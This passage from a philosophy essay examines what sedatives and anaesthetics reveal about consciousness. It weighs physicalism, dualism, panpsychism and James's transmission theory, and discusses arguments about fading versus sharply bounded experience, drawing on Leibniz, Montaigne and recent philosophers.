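The evidence does rule out the idea that the mind works well by itself and uses the body only to gather information and carry out orders, like a pilot in a ship. If a sedative merely disconnected the pilot's instruments and controls, she would still think as clearly as ever. But sedated people who can still talk are often confused as well as poorly informed. And in the experiment with heat and cold on the face, morphine changed how much the stimuli hurt but not how hot or cold they seemed, which is hard to explain as a simple disconnection.

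Physicalists, who think that experience is physical, have the simplest account of why drugs alter it. If experience is a brain process, changing the process is changing the experience. Some add that an identity needs no explanation, since nobody asks why Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, object that scientists have accepted such identities only once a theory explained them, as quantum chemistry did for the properties of compounds. Charting which drug doses go with which experiences doesn't provide that kind of theory.

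Property dualists think that experience is a non-physical property of the brain, and that basic laws of nature connect it to the brain's physical properties. On this view, a drug changes experience by changing those physical properties. Dualists disagree about whether experience also affects the brain. If it does, some physical events have non-physical causes, contrary to a principle that scientists value highly. If experience doesn't affect the brain, a volunteer's dream doesn't help cause her description of it. That is awkward, because most of the evidence that drugs change experience consists of such descriptions. These dualists can answer that one brain process causes both the dream and the description, so the description can still be accurate.

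Much like Tye, panpsychists think that the smallest parts of matter have a very simple form of consciousness. They can say that propofol changes only how the brain's parts work together. But they still have to explain how many tiny experiences could combine into one person's experience. Anaesthesia raises the reverse problem of why a patient's experience should stop while the experiences of her particles continue.

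William James suggested another possibility in a lecture on immortality in 1897. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that some things function by producing, as a kettle produces steam, and others by transmitting, as coloured glass lets light through and changes its colour. James said the brain may transmit consciousness, in which case consciousness might survive the brain's death. He took an explanation of drowsiness from the psychologist Gustav Fechner. Brain activity has to reach a certain threshold before consciousness comes through, and in a drowsy person the threshold rises, so less comes through. A sedative would raise the threshold further.

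No relation between dose and experience could refute James's theory that the brain transmits consciousness from elsewhere, because he can say that the drug reduces how much the brain lets through. But the theory also has to explain each drug's particular effects through changes in the brain. Ketamine gives people long dreams, midazolam stops them forming memories, and morphine can make a pain less awful. If the brain determines all of this, it is unclear what the consciousness from elsewhere contributes. James answered that we understand how the brain could produce consciousness no better than how it could transmit it. He was right that neither theory solves the hard problem, but the production theory doesn't need a source of consciousness outside the brain.

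Suppose someone starts out giving a probability of 20 per cent to each of five views: physicalism, property dualism, panpsychism, transmission and the pilot in the ship. Suppose also that drugs would certainly affect thought and feeling if any of the first four were true, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing so if the last were true. Once she learns that drugs do have these effects, the pilot's probability falls to about 0.25 per cent, and each of the others rises to about 24.9 per cent. She has excellent evidence against the pilot, but no new reason to prefer any one of the other four to the rest. If she prefers physicalism to transmission, it must be for some other reason, such as simplicity.

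### From fading to no puzzle

Someone might hope to get rid of the hard problem altogether. If consciousness simply fades out as the brain slows down, it may seem no more mysterious than a fire burning low:

1. As the dose rises, experience fades gradually to nothing.
2. If something fades gradually to nothing as its physical basis weakens, there is no deep puzzle about why that basis produces it.
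3. So there is no deep puzzle about why the brain produces experience.

The first premise isn't true of everyone, since some unresponsive people have vivid dreams. But suppose it is true of the woman on the trolley, and her experience gradually fades and then stops.

The second premise is still false. A magnet's pull on a nail weakens smoothly with distance, and people could have plotted that curve long before anyone knew why magnets pull. A faint experience also raises the hard problem just as much as a vivid one does.

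Leibniz is a counterexample to this line of thought, because he believed that perceptions come in every degree, down to the imperceptible, and still thought that no machine could explain them. In the *Monadology* he imagines a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until you could walk around inside it as in a mill. You would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to something without parts. That conclusion goes too far, because a visitor among water molecules wouldn't see anything wet either, yet water is wet. But if a sedative slowed the machine and stopped half its parts, the visitor would be no closer to understanding why it felt anything.

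A more careful version of the argument is that if scientists could explain every small increase in experience, from none to full alertness, nothing would be left to explain. This is true, but one of those increases is the step from no experience to a little, and explaining that step is the hard problem on a small scale.

Godfrey-Smith tries to make the first step less daunting. He says that thinking of experience as a cluster of gradually evolved abilities closes much of the gap between brain and experience for him, but that such intuitions don't count for much by themselves. He also thinks that part of the gap is the harmless difference between describing a creature and being one. If he is right, though, the mystery shrinks because of the account of what these abilities are, not because they appeared gradually or because propofol removes them gradually.

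A fading mind may be becoming unconscious rather than non-mental. The philosopher Colin McGinn points out that when you talk to a friend, you are in some sense conscious of her name even if you aren't thinking of it, and that other names are much harder to bring to mind. He infers that the conscious mind shades into the unconscious mind, but not that the mind shades into matter. He thinks unconscious thoughts and memories are a deep problem too.

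Other philosophers reject the hard problem for reasons unrelated to fading. Illusionists, as Rosenthal and Weisberg describe them, agree that science couldn't explain the kind of experience the hard problem is about, but think it doesn't exist. They want to explain why people are so sure that it does. In the case of the woman on the trolley, they would explain how her brain detects the voices, why she would insist that hearing them feels like something, and how propofol stops both.

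Critics object that if she seems to hear a murmur, she is already having an experience. Illusionists answer that seeming is just the brain representing something a certain way. Many people find this impossible to believe, but it would be just as hard to believe if the murmur stopped suddenly instead of fading.

Rosenthal and Weisberg think we can drop the hard problem without denying consciousness. They say the problem depends on an "inscrutable" concept of consciousness, one that rules out in advance any explanation in other terms. They see no good reason to accept this concept, because introspection makes mistakes and thought experiments about zombies ask us to imagine a finished science that nobody has. Intuition alone couldn't have shown how water could be H₂O either, and chemists were right to ignore it. Rosenthal and Weisberg expect psychologists to explain consciousness in many small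 steps, much as biologists explain elephants without going directly from atoms to the whole animal. They favour the higher-order theory.

They are right that the lack of an accepted theory today doesn't show that there will never be one. Their diagnosis of the hard problem is less convincing. They say it is reasonable to ask why broadcasting information, as global workspace theory describes, should lead to there being something it is like for the person, and that asking this doesn't require an inscrutable concept. But this question is the hard problem applied to one theory. If we can ask it about broadcasting without ruling out an answer, we can also ask it about being aware of one's own mental states. The higher-order theory therefore needs an answer too, though it may have a good one.

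### From a sharp boundary to a non-physical mind

The opposite argument starts from the idea that a person either has some experience or has none:

1. The brain processes behind experience change gradually as the dose rises.
2. At every moment, either the patient definitely has experience or she definitely has none.
3. If experience were one of those brain processes, there would be moments when neither was definitely true.
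4. So experience isn't one of those brain processes.

A physicalist could reject the first premise. A pump can raise the dose smoothly without the brain changing smoothly, and in one propofol study the flow of information across the cortex collapsed around the time people stopped responding. Godfrey-Smith says that a sudden switch in experience during smooth biological change "seems dualistic", but that it would not seem so if the physical change were like a phase transition. But even a sudden collapse takes time, as freezing does, so it would only make the borderline period very short.

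The third premise is also doubtful, because a smooth process can have an exact end. A braking car slows down through every speed between 30 miles an hour and zero, but it is definitely moving until it stops. Kant's fading soul could end in the same way. Let D be the woman's amount of consciousness, and suppose that t minutes after the injection

D = 10 − t, until t = 10, and D = 0 from then on.

At nine minutes she has one unit of D left, and one second before D reaches zero she has about 0.017. D falls without a jump, and there is no borderline period because she is conscious whenever D is above zero. If D is a physical quantity, then experience is physical, the brain changes smoothly, and the boundary between consciousness and unconsciousness is sharp.

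Integrated information theory has this form. The disadvantage is that such a quantity may never reach zero in a living brain, however much propofol the patient receives. To avoid this, a physicalist could put the boundary higher, say at D = 3, but then she has to explain why it belongs there.

Physicalists can reject the second premise in two ways. Some accept borderline experience, which Schwitzgebel defends. Others, like Papineau, think the vagueness may be only in our concepts. Each brain process may be definitely present or definitely absent, but nobody has settled which one the word "conscious" refers to. Similarly, a teenager has lived an exact number of days, even if there is no exact day on which he stops being young. On this view, the second premise sounds obvious only because we assume that "conscious" picks out a single property.

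Experiments could count against the first premise, but it is hard to see how they could establish the second. A volunteer can't report the moment her experience ends, and a brain recording shows a sharp boundary in experience only if we already know which brain process to look at. So support for the second premise has to come mainly from philosophical arguments like those of Simon and Antony.

If consciousness does have a sharp boundary, dualists would need to explain it too. A law that experience accompanies "widely available" information wouldn't produce an exact boundary, because "widely" is vague. The law would have to specify something like an exact number of neurons firing within an exact number of milliseconds. A dualist might accept such a number as a brute fact, as physicists accept the speed of light. But a physicalist could then say that experience is the property of having that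 many neurons firing in that time, and both theories would contain an arbitrary number.

A sharp boundary would therefore be a serious problem for any theory that explains experience in vague terms, whether physicalist or dualist. For property dualists, the consequences would also depend on whether experience affects the brain. If it does, its sudden disappearance should change brain activity in a way that the brain's earlier physical state doesn't account for, and researchers could in principle look for that change. If experience has no effects, its disappearance would change nothing observable, and an anaesthetist could never find out whether it had happened at 2.61 micrograms or at 2.7.

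Believing in an immaterial soul doesn't commit anyone to a sharp boundary in experience either. Leibniz thought that simple substances, including souls, can begin only by creation and end only by annihilation, all at once, but that their perceptions become more and less distinct by degrees. A soul could therefore exist throughout while its owner drifted gradually in and out of awareness. Lee similarly points out that the picture of an inner light is neutral about physicalism. People once found ordinary light inexplicable, and electromagnetic theory later explained it.

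### People who were barely there

Some of the best descriptions of faint consciousness come from people who were regaining consciousness. The sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne once collided with another rider and lay senseless for so long that his companions took him for dead. He later wrote that when his sight began to return, it was so dim that he could make out only light. On the way home he apparently asked for a horse for his wife, because he had seen her stumbling on the rough road. The request sounded sensible, but Montaigne says he didn't know where he was coming from or going, and that the request didn't seem to come from him at all.

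Accounts like this add to the first argument because they describe a change in the person's thinking that behaviour can hide. Anyone listening to Montaigne would have thought him more alert than he felt. Such accounts also help show that an experience can have very little in it. But an experience of only light is still an experience, so it does not support the view that the hard problem disappears when consciousness is faint.

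Recollections of regaining consciousness can't tell us whether consciousness has a sharp boundary. The first thing Montaigne remembered was an experience, and he couldn't have remembered the time when he had none. If he had said that the light came on suddenly, it might only have been his memory that started suddenly, and if he had said that it came on gradually, he would already have been conscious when it was dim.

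They also cannot show us what experience is. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that a pain's painful feeling may be essential to it when it is conscious, but deny that the feeling reveals the pain's underlying nature. The same is surely true of feeling barely there. A patient who says that she felt her brain shutting down is adding her knowledge of anaesthetics to what she felt. A patient with different beliefs might say that her soul was slipping away, even though both may have felt exactly the same thing.

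Drugs can also make people feel that they have understood the whole matter. James inhaled nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and took notes while he felt an overwhelming sense of metaphysical insight. He said the most coherent sentence he wrote was that there are "no differences but differences of degree between different degrees of difference and no difference". After the gas wore off, he could see that most of his notes would strike a sober reader as drivel.
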